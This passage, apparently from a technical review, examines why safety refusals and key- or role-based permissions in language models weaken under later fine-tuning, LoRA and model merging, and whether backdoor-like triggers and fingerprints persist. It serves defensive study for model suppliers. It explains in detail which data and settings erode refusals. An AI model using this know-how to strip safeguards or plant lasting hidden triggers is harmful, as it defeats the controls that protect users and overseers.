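| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

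Glass and colleagues summarise each run with a preservation score, the share of the installed effect that remains:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{ft}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{steer}}},$$

where the three refusal rates $R$ belong to the original model, the model after later fine-tuning and the freshly edited model. For Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training this is (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01), or 0.47. The mean over the five models was 0.31 after supervised training and 0.98 after reinforcement training. In other words, the removal of refusals lost 69% of its effect in the first case and 2% in the second.

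Glass and colleagues warn against concluding that reinforcement training is gentler than supervised training, because the two kinds of run used different data and settings. The supervised runs had a learning rate ten times as high and included written refusals for the model to imitate. In the reinforcement runs, the model never saw a written refusal and could learn only from low scores on harmful answers.

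Brevity lasted better under supervised training, with a mean score of 0.73, but results varied by model. All three Llama models kept their short answers completely. SOLAR returned to its original length, and Qwen3 14B returned most of the way, although its answers had been short from the start and the change was only about ten tokens. Under reinforcement training, brevity survived in every model, with a mean of 1.03. The researchers' explanation is that OpenOrca contains refusals, which work directly against the first edit, but little that works against brevity. This fits the averages but doesn't explain why SOLAR returned to its original length.

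Across all 20 runs, later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights, even where the earlier behaviour had returned in full. A supplier therefore can't confirm that a trained behaviour survives by checking that the edit is still present in the weights file, and somebody has to test the model by asking it questions.

The study is only indirect evidence about permissions, both because the behaviours applied to every user and because they came from an edit instead of training. Its main lesson probably still applies, so the part of a permission most at risk is the part that the customer's data contradicts. The invented example of two customers with different support tickets followed the same pattern.

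### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it should disturb a trained behaviour less. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models both ways on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, with the same number of examples, and full fine-tuning did more damage on every dataset. But Wang and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen3 8B when they trained on the 1,000 examples they had ranked as riskiest.

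| Work | Model | Harmful compliance after LoRA | After full fine-tuning | Learning rates (LoRA, full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 34% to 59% | 54% to 84% | 0.0002, 0.00002 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 23% to 34% | 41% to 71% | 0.0002, 0.00002 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, riskiest examples | 41% to 71% | 11% | 0.00005, 0.000005 |

Both groups set the learning rate for full fine-tuning to a tenth of LoRA's, which is common practice, but got opposite results. Their experiments differed in several other ways. Cao and colleagues attached adapters only to the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, while their full fine-tuning changed every part of the network, so the gap they found between the two methods may come from which weights changed. Their full fine-tuning runs also used four times the learning rate of Wang and colleagues'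 full runs. Neither group designed its experiment to isolate LoRA's effect on refusals.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning more carefully on a related task, sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, with 15 runs per method. With the best learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference too small to matter. Choosing a better rate had raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points. The experiment measured how well a model learns a new task, not what it forgets, but it shows that the effect of a badly chosen learning rate can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods.

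There is some evidence that LoRA preserves what a model learned earlier. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) added refusals to models that were already good at mathematics, science and programming. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning, while LoRA made them about as safe and kept most of their reasoning ability. These models learned to reason before they learned to refuse, which is the reverse of the supplier's position.

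LoRA seems to protect safety training best when the run is short and the adapter covers few matrices. It protects poorly when the customer trains the adapter heavily, as Wang and colleagues did by making ten passes through their examples. Even in the comparison that favours LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rose from under 1% to at least 34%. A "LoRA only" licence term would lower the risk in some cases, but no supplier should treat it as a safeguard for a permission.

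### Why the results disagree

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety training. But in Glass and colleagues' control runs (the last column of their table), unedited models were fine-tuned on 262,144 examples and their refusal rate rose slightly, from 90% to 94%. Most of that rise came from one model, SOLAR. The other four averaged about 98% before and after.

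The findings conflict partly because several of the studies behind the 100-example claim searched for the harmless examples that do the most damage. The 9-point rise that Cao and colleagues found after 200 ordinary examples is a better guide to the effect of a random hundred support tickets. But selection doesn't explain why Cao and colleagues' results differ from Glass and colleagues', since both groups used ordinary data. Both also fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, yet one group's models ended with 54% to 84% harmful compliance and the other's with 99% refusals.

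Scoring can make a model's safety training appear to collapse when it hasn't. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on multiple-choice science questions, and its measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When they read answers from models trained this way, many were incoherent, often a single letter, and the automatic judge had marked many of those as unsafe. Results also depend on whether the scoring method looks for refusals or for unsafe content. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with a safety classifier on 91,090 answers, and the two disagreed on about 11%. Nearly all of those were harmless answers that contained no explicit refusal. Asif and Amiri's tables treat refusal and compliance as exact opposites, so they have no category for such answers.

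None of this is large enough to explain the gap on Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 93% of the answers from fully fine-tuned models. Glass and colleagues' judge agreed with a phrase search on 92% of 3,000 answers.

**The developer's alignment method** can't explain the gap either, since the model was the same. It may explain differences between models, but refusals weakened in all eight models that Cao and colleagues tested, even though their developers used different mixtures of supervised training, preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). Nobody has varied the alignment method while holding the rest fixed. Models that begin with weak refusals have more room to improve, as SOLAR and Qwen3 4B did, though Ministral also began with weak refusals and got much worse.

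**Learning rate and length of training.** Wang and colleagues raised their learning rate tenfold in some experiments to produce stronger damage, so the learning rate clearly matters. Glass and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001, half the 0.00002 in Cao and colleagues' full runs, but trained for 1,024 steps rather than 200. With the optimiser both groups used, step size roughly follows the learning rate, so Glass and colleagues' models could have moved about two and a half times as far in total, yet they kept their refusals. However, Glass and colleagues averaged 256 examples at each step, compared with Cao and colleagues' eight, which makes updates steadier.

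Longer training does not by itself protect safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety recover over later passes through the data, but Qwen3 8B became steadily less safe as Wang and colleagues increased the amount of Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples.

A prompt template is the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, including any system prompt. Using the correct template during fine-tuning isn't enough to preserve refusals, since Cao and colleagues formatted all their training data with each model's own template and refusals still weakened. The template's contents at test time can matter a great deal. When Roh and colleagues gave some of their worst-affected audio models a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful compliance fell to nearly zero on one of the two test sets, which shows that the refusals had weakened but not disappeared.

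This also means two groups can report very different damage for the same weights if only one tests with a safety prompt. For a permission, the equivalent would be restating the salary rule in the system prompt after tuning. This takes little effort and is worth trying, and it has some direct support from Li and colleagues' finding that stable system prompts helped trained triggers survive. The test afterwards has to include both roles.

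**Refusals in the data** look like the most likely explanation for the controls. They made up 0.1% of Glass and colleagues' OpenOrca sample, or roughly 260 examples. After the edit had cut the model's refusal rate to 6%, training on that sample brought it back up to 61%, and examples that can help rebuild a behaviour can plausibly maintain it. At the same rate, a run of 1,600 examples would contain one or two refusals.

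A result from Asif and Amiri is a problem for this explanation. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on OpenOrca, with LoRA, and it refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests afterwards. A smaller sample, which would contain fewer refusals, could explain the low rate, as could harsher training settings. Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals in the training data, and they say that experiment is needed to settle how much it matters.

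The effect of harmless data probably also depends on which behaviour it rewards. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data can weaken refusals when it rewards answering requests that the model had tended to refuse. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their tests.

A supplier who can see a customer's tickets before training could start by counting the refusals in them. For a permission, the supplier also has to record who was refused, because refusals given to everyone could teach the assistant to refuse human resources staff too.

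## Why trained refusals weaken and why some trained behaviours last

A supplier who counts the refusals in a customer's tickets assumes that later training weakens a behaviour only when the new data contradict it. Several competing theories imply different checks. Almost all the evidence is about general refusals.

### The refusal margin

Before a model writes the first token of a reply, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, take the highest score among tokens that usually open a refusal and subtract the highest score among tokens that usually open a helpful answer. The result is the refusal margin:

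$$m(\theta) = s_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) - s_{\text{comply}}(\theta).$$

The model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so a margin of 2 makes the refusal opening $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the helpful one. This margin is easier to measure than the one defined earlier for the clerk's salary question because it compares only the openings of replies instead of whole replies.

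One step of training on support tickets moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the tickets and $\eta$ the learning rate. To first order, the margin on the salary question changes by

$$m(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}) - m(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla m \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}.$$

If the dot product is positive, each step that improves the ticket replies also makes the salary refusal a little less likely. If it is zero, the likelihood of refusal stays the same, and if it is negative, refusal becomes more likely. The product can be positive even if the tickets never mention salaries, because training that raises the score of helpful openings on printer questions will probably raise their score on other questions too.

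In an invented example, the assistant starts with a margin of 2 on the clerk's question, and each training step on the tickets lowers it by 0.02. The margin reaches zero after 100 steps, and one step later the assistant favours the helpful opening, even though none of the steps included a restricted request. If the assistant always picks the likelier opening, it still refuses every time when tested after 99 steps. If it samples between the two openings according to their probabilities, it answers 12% of the time at the start, 27% after 50 steps and 50% after 100.

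Real margins don't fall at a constant rate, but Wang and colleagues saw a similar delay. They trained a copy of each model on harmful answers and called the resulting change in its weights a danger direction. Then they measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moved the original model in that direction. When they trained Qwen3 8B on Dolly, the weights moved 6 units in that direction while an automatic safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. A model that started with some margin would behave this way. However, the decline was more even when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca.

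On this view, a trained behaviour lasts when the later data barely work against it, or when its initial margin is too large for them to erase. That would explain why the short answers in Glass and colleagues' experiment mostly remained after the refusals were removed.

### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as released, with extra safety training on 256 examples, and with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned each version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, using full fine-tuning in some runs and LoRA in others. The table gives harmful compliance rates.

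| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
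| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred randomly chosen harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. The Dolly dataset did about as much damage, as did Alpaca on a Llama model whose extra safety training used preference pairs. LoRA fine-tuning preserved refusals well with 100 examples, but less well in all six cases as the number of examples grew.

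Full fine-tuning used harsh settings, with five passes through the examples and a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the rate at which Glass and colleagues' models kept their refusals. It also damaged more than safety in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, which fell from 66% to 52% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The matching Qwen model is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because it lost only 3 points on the exam while its harmful compliance rose from 0% to 72%.

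### Fisher information and the last layer

Guo and colleagues explain this fragility with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. Imagine nudging the weights slightly in one direction and recording how much the probability of each refusal changes. In some directions almost nothing happens. In others the refusals change a lot, and those directions have high Fisher information. For $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$, the researchers estimate

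$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the refusal. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^{\top}Fv$ is the average squared effect of a nudge along $v$. Its largest possible value is the sharpness. A small move $\Delta$ away from the safety-trained weights changes the model's behaviour by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. If the sharpness is 4, a move of 0.1 in the most sensitive direction costs 0.02, and if it is 44.8 the same move costs 0.224.

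The refusals depended on few directions. In each part of the network, the largest sensitivity accounted for 49% of the total of the top 64 on refusals and 27% on science questions. Extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway in the late layers that turns recognition into refusal.

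The sharpness figures are weaker support for this than they look. The researchers computed each $g_i$ on a fixed refusal, and that gradient shrinks as the model assigns the refusal a higher probability. Sharpness should therefore fall when safety training succeeds and rise when refusals fade, whatever the cause. The 11.2-fold rise may be partly a result of refusals fading. That can't fully explain it, though, because sharpness would then probably have risen in the middle layers too.

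The team also tried activation patching, which copies part of one model's internal state into another during a run. They gave the same harmful request to the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version, replaced the fine-tuned model's state after one layer with the safety-trained model's, and let the run finish. They scored each patch by how much of the gap between the two models' average margins it closed. For example, if the average margin were −3 for the fine-tuned model and 5 for the safety-trained one, a patch that raised the fine-tuned model's margin to 1 would close half the gap.

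Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse patch made the safety-trained model favour compliance. Guo and colleagues take this as proof that the last layer is the main cause. But after the last layer, the model only rescales the output and converts it into token scores, so a patch there replaces nearly everything that determines the first token. It would restore most of the margin even if the damage had begun much earlier.

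### What remains readable inside the model

Cao and colleagues tested whether recognition survives in many more models. For each original model, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal state) to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions.

The probes read the state at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. At the end of the request, they separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Models that kept less separation there tended to show a larger rise in compliance with harmful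 requests (rank correlation −0.87).

Some of that loss is general degradation from fine-tuning. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse at the second point after every fine-tune, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

The internal change also came early. In runs that ended with weak refusals, the separation had fallen by half after 25 of 200 steps, which was close to its total decline. Harmful compliance had by then made less than half of its eventual rise. A margin that shrinks before it crosses zero would produce the same order of events.

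These results support Guo and colleagues' view that recognition survives, but not their focus on the last layer. In five of the eight original models, the change was visible by the halfway point of the network. Cao and colleagues also caution that a probe can detect information in a model's state that the model may not use.

The ease of restoring refusals looks like further evidence that fine-tuning leaves some of the safety training intact. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making replies begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the worst rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without any further training. That drop is weak evidence, though, because text that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal even when the model has had no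 safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tried refusal openings on a Llama 2 7B model that had never had safety training, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%.

### Conflicting gradients

A popular explanation is that refusals weaken because of particular training examples whose gradient updates make the model less safe. If this is right, a customer could remove those examples and fine-tune safely on the rest.

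To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by conflict, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 lowest-ranked examples from each method. Harmful compliance still reached 53% to 55% with one method and 62% to 71% with the other, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking methods were at fault. They compared the same two methods with their own, which scores an example by how far it pushes the weights in the danger direction and away from a matching safety direction. On the same model and dataset, training on the examples rated safest led to 27% and 39% harmful compliance with the two older methods, and 0.4% with theirs. However, they used LoRA, and nobody has tried their ranking under the harsher full fine-tuning that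 Guo and colleagues used.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. In plain gradient descent with small steps, the dot product above gives the whole change in the margin, so the margin can fall only if the gradients conflict at some point during training. It is still unclear whether a measurement taken before training can predict that conflict.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it often can't. Write $g$ for the gradient of the customer's loss at the start and $t$ for training time. The weights then move by approximately

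$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term is straight-line movement, and the second bends the path because the gradient changes as the weights move. If $g$ has no component in the directions that refusals are sensitive to, a check at the start will show no conflict. But the second term can still carry the weights into those directions, by a distance that grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

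The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes that the training path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues' experiments tested a simpler measure, the overlap between a finished fine-tune and those directions. They say calculating the bending itself still takes too much computation. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but under LoRA it did not clearly predict harm. Wang and colleagues' measurements don't fit the theory well either, because the drift they tracked was fastest at the start. They measured a different set of directions, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

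### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues (2024) traced the weakness of trained refusals to the first few words of a reply. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its token probabilities differed from those of the model without safety training mostly in the first few tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful content 42% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the opening tokens most, and six steps raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 88%.

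If safety training mostly affects the opening tokens of a reply, protecting those tokens should preserve it. Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not move far from the original model's, while those of later tokens could change fairly freely. They tested this on Llama 2 with three harmless tasks.

| Task | Harmful compliance, normal training | With opening tokens protected |
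|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The model learned the first two tasks almost as well with protection as without it, but did somewhat worse at mathematics. This is good evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect followed. They ran the same tests on a Gemma model, but those results add little because that model lost hardly any refusals under normal training.

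This account is incomplete. After Guo and colleagues forced replies to open with an apology, one fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers to 35% of harmful requests, so some of the damage must lie beyond the opening. Safety training can also take effect later in the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of that training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision. A supplier whose assistant reasons before it replies shouldn't expect protecting the first five tokens to be enough.

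### A return to pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In their mathematical model, which treats training as data compression, further training worsens the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size. The fit to a safety dataset a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data would therefore worsen about a thousand times as much.

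They tested this in two ways. First, they saved versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning. In every comparison, training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. Second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster at first, and this effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

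Ji and colleagues used unsafe data in that second test, so it shows what happens when later training directly opposes safety. Extending the result to support tickets is a further step, and several findings on harmless data count against it:

- Both of Guo and colleagues' models kept more of their refusals after 10,000 extra safety examples than after 256, on Alpaca and on Dolly.
- In Cao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B lost fewer refusals than Qwen3 8B.
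- Mathematics and medical questions left most of Cao and colleagues' models unchanged, though a general pull towards pretraining should act whatever the task.

In Glass and colleagues' models, refusals also came back while the weight edit that had removed them stayed almost intact. The models moved towards their earlier safety training and away from pretraining, probably because the new data contained some refusals. Pretraining may well pull models back towards it, but the content of the new data seems to matter more.

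### Components shared with other skills

Refusals might also weaken because the parts of the network that produce them have other functions. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the small units that carry information between tokens. They switched off one head at a time in Llama 3 8B and recorded how the probabilities of true answers, false answers and refusals changed. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. When they suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model complied with harmful requests more often.

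Pushing the model's internal state towards truthfulness also made it comply with more harmful requests. At the strongest setting, its score on a truthfulness test rose from 14% to 26%, but its compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 75%. A milder push raised the truthfulness score by about one point, with harmful compliance at 2%.

If this account is right, training a model to recall facts should weaken its refusals. But in Cao and colleagues' tests, training on medical exam questions left Llama 3.1 8B's refusals almost intact. Mahmoud and colleagues also intervened directly on the model's heads, so their experiments show that the overlap exists but not how much ordinary fine-tuning disturbs it.

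These accounts are more compatible than the papers make them sound. Shared components can cause gradients to conflict, and that conflict would first change a reply in its opening tokens.

### Two margins for a key

A key in the prompt works much like a backdoor trigger, since both are rare strings that switch the model to a different behaviour. Evidence on whether triggers last is mixed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary triggers lose much of their effect over several rounds of harmless fine-tuning, while some triggers persist almost completely.

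That evidence covers only the model's behaviour when the trigger is present. For a permission to work, the model must also refuse when the key is absent, and either behaviour can fail without the other. What follows is inference from the refusal experiments.

Let $m_0$ be the refusal margin on a restricted question without the key and $m_k$ the margin on the same question with it. The permission works only if $m_0$ is above zero and $m_k$ is below zero. The numbers in this table are invented.

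| Situation | $m_0$, no key | $m_k$, with key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4 | −4 | Both correct |
| Tickets reward answering, and both margins fall by 5 | −1 | −9 | False permits |
| Tickets contain many refusals, and both margins rise by 5 | 9 | 1 | False denials |
| The key loses most of its effect | 4 | 1 | False denials |

The refusal without a key is probably the more vulnerable half of the behaviour when tickets reward answering. It is an ordinary refusal on a restricted topic, so everything that weakens general refusals should weaken it too. The tickets also resemble the prompts the model should refuse, because they have no key, and nearly all of them train the model to help.

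Unlocking with the key is partly protected from later fine-tuning. Tickets almost never contain a string like SudoLM's ten random tokens, so training on them does not directly teach the model to respond differently to the key. Training does alter the layers that carry the key's influence to the answer, which could weaken its effect, but it also makes the model more likely to answer in general, including when the key is present. In the second row of the table, a customer who tested only the key would find that it worked every time, even though the model also answered everyone without it.

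Roles are different because a role line can appear in every ticket. If thousands of tickets carry the warehouse role and all get helpful answers, the model may learn to be more helpful to warehouse staff specifically, even when they ask about salaries. Keeping the supplier's usual role line in the training data still seems wise, but the data should then also include some refusals for that role.

Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that, if roles behave like harmfulness, the asker's role would remain readable in the model's internal state after fine-tuning but have less influence on the answer. Repair might then take only a few examples, as it did for general refusals, but they would have to cover both margins. Ten refusals to the clerk might restore the salary rule, but without matching answers for human resources, they could raise both margins and make the model refuse the payroll office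 too. Guo and colleagues' checks after recovery would have missed this problem, because they tested general knowledge with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which don't show whether a model has begun to refuse legitimate requests.

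## What merging models and stacking adapters do to a permission

Merging changes a model's weights without any training, but it can move the same two margins. A customer might merge the salary assistant with a model that writes better German, or load a second adapter on top of the first. The evidence, except for one system called Locket, comes from general refusals, toxicity tests and secret triggers, so most of it applies to permissions only by analogy.

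### Averaging and adding

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a shared base model, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ two models fine-tuned from it. Weight averaging takes a share $\alpha$ of one and the rest of the other:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2 .$$

The other common method works with task updates, the differences $\delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ that fine-tuning made. It adds them to the base at chosen strengths:

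$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1\delta_1 + \lambda_2\delta_2 .$$

When the two strengths sum to 1, the formulas give the same model. An equal average therefore applies each parent's training at half strength.

Each LoRA adapter's update is a product $BA$, so stacking two adapters gives $W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. Software has to add the products. If it adds the factors first, the result $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$ also contains the untrained cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$.

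Suppose the base model has a refusal margin of −3 on the clerk's salary question, so it answers, and permission training adds 5. With the full permission update, the margin is +2 and the assistant refuses. If the margin changes linearly with the fraction of the update applied, half the update gives −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 and the assistant reveals the salary. The assistant refuses only if more than 3/5 of the update is applied.

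The second model in the merge also changes the margin. In this invented table, the permission update adds 5 to the clerk's margin and nothing to human resources' margin, and the second model shifts both by the same amount.

| Second model's effect | Average: clerk, HR | Result | Sum: clerk, HR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | −0.5, −3 | False permits | 2, −3 | Both correct |
| More willing to answer (−3) | −2, −4.5 | False permits | −1, −6 | False permits |
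| More inclined to refuse (+4) | 1.5, −1 | Both correct | 6, 1 | False denials |

Merging dilutes the permission only if the second parent model lacks it. If two departments each fine-tune the released assistant and then average their versions, both parents contain the full permission update. The merged model's margin is the released assistant's margin plus the average of the two departments' changes to it, so opposite changes can cancel.

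Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why the parents need a common ancestor. Models trained separately from scratch arrange their internal units in unrelated orders, so averaging combines weights that do different jobs. Models fine-tuned from one base keep the order and usually stay close together. For an equal average, the survey gives the bound

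$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ curves. Doubling the distance between the parents makes the allowed damage four times as large. This offers little comfort about a permission, because the comparison is with the parents' average loss. If only one parent learned the salary rule, that average is already poor on the clerk's question.

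### Mixing the base model back in

Customers have a good reason to merge a chat model with its own base, because the result can be more accurate than either. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this to reduce overconfidence. They also ran ToxiGen, a hate speech test where a higher score means a safer model.

| Share of chat-model weights | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
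|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% (base only) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Gemma lost 28 points when merged with 10% base weights, but its instruction-following score fell only from 77.1% to 76.2%, and its accuracy on a hard general exam rose from 39.8% to 41.4%. A customer who checked only those two results would have thought the merge had gone well.

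Linear interpolation between the two Gemma models would predict a score of 82.1 at 90%. The actual score is much lower, but the margins could still have changed linearly, because many narrow margins could cross zero together. However, ToxiGen does not measure refusals, and Gemma's almost constant score from 0% to 50% suggests that the test had reached its floor.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging with a public base adds no new risk, since the merged model must be at least as safe as the base. However, their Qwen merges scored slightly below the base, at 57.8 to 59.3. The argument also fits permissions poorly. If the supplier trained confidential salaries into the assistant, the public base never contained them, and a merge could keep the salaries while weakening the refusal to reveal them.

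Strengthening the update instead is risky. When researchers applied Gemma's chat training at double strength, the model's instruction-following score fell sharply to 10.3%. That experiment scaled all of the chat training, so a supplier might be able to strengthen a small permission update more safely, but would have to test this.

### Keys and triggers after a merge

Model fingerprints more closely resemble a permission unlocked by a secret string. A fingerprint is a prompt that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unusual way, so that the owner can later recognise copies. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B and then averaged the model with versions that had none.

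| Share of fingerprinted model | Fingerprints surviving, merged with base | Merged with chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| 70% | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 74.1% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 11.7% | 10.6% |

This is roughly what we would expect from the margin example if each fingerprint had its own threshold. About three quarters of the fingerprints still worked at half strength, and few needed more than 90% strength. With a permission, losing the trigger would mean wrongly denying someone who has the key. Fingerprints have no restricted answer to withhold, so the experiment can't measure how many people without the key would get in.

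Other fingerprint studies disagree about which triggers survive merging. *DNF* (2026) found that a method using rare tokens survived much better than rival methods, and suggested that such tokens are less entangled with the model's ordinary behaviour. *KinGuard* (2026) tested a version of the same method by merging Llama 2 7B with a mathematics model, and the fingerprints quickly disappeared. KinGuard's fingerprints, which it trains as a body of knowledge instead of isolated trigger and reply pairs, stayed near 100% under four merging methods. DNF's comparison used Mistral and an instruction-tuned partner, so the choice of model or partner may explain the disagreement. A supplier can't assume that a key made of random tokens, like SudoLM's, will survive every merge.

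### When one parent dominates

A merge can also preserve refusals but lose a finer judgement. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests. They then merged the two at equal weight.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
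|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Simple average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

TIES discards small weight changes. Where the remaining changes differ in direction, it keeps the direction of the larger ones and averages the changes that agree. DARE first drops changes at random. Both methods favour whichever parent model changed more, and here the refusal update was four to five times as large as the other update in each layer. The two updates were almost perpendicular, so they did not simply oppose each other.

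Dataset size doesn't fully explain the result. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data from about 262,000 examples to 9,000, to match the grading data, the simple average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES graded more prompts correctly (20.0%) but refused only 29.2% of adversarial prompts.

The collapse in grading scores may also overstate what the merged models lost. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, and the original model scored 0.3%, so most failures were probably replies that contained no valid grade. The merged models may have stopped giving valid grades but kept some ability to recognise harm, much as the probes described earlier could still detect harmfulness in models that had stopped refusing.

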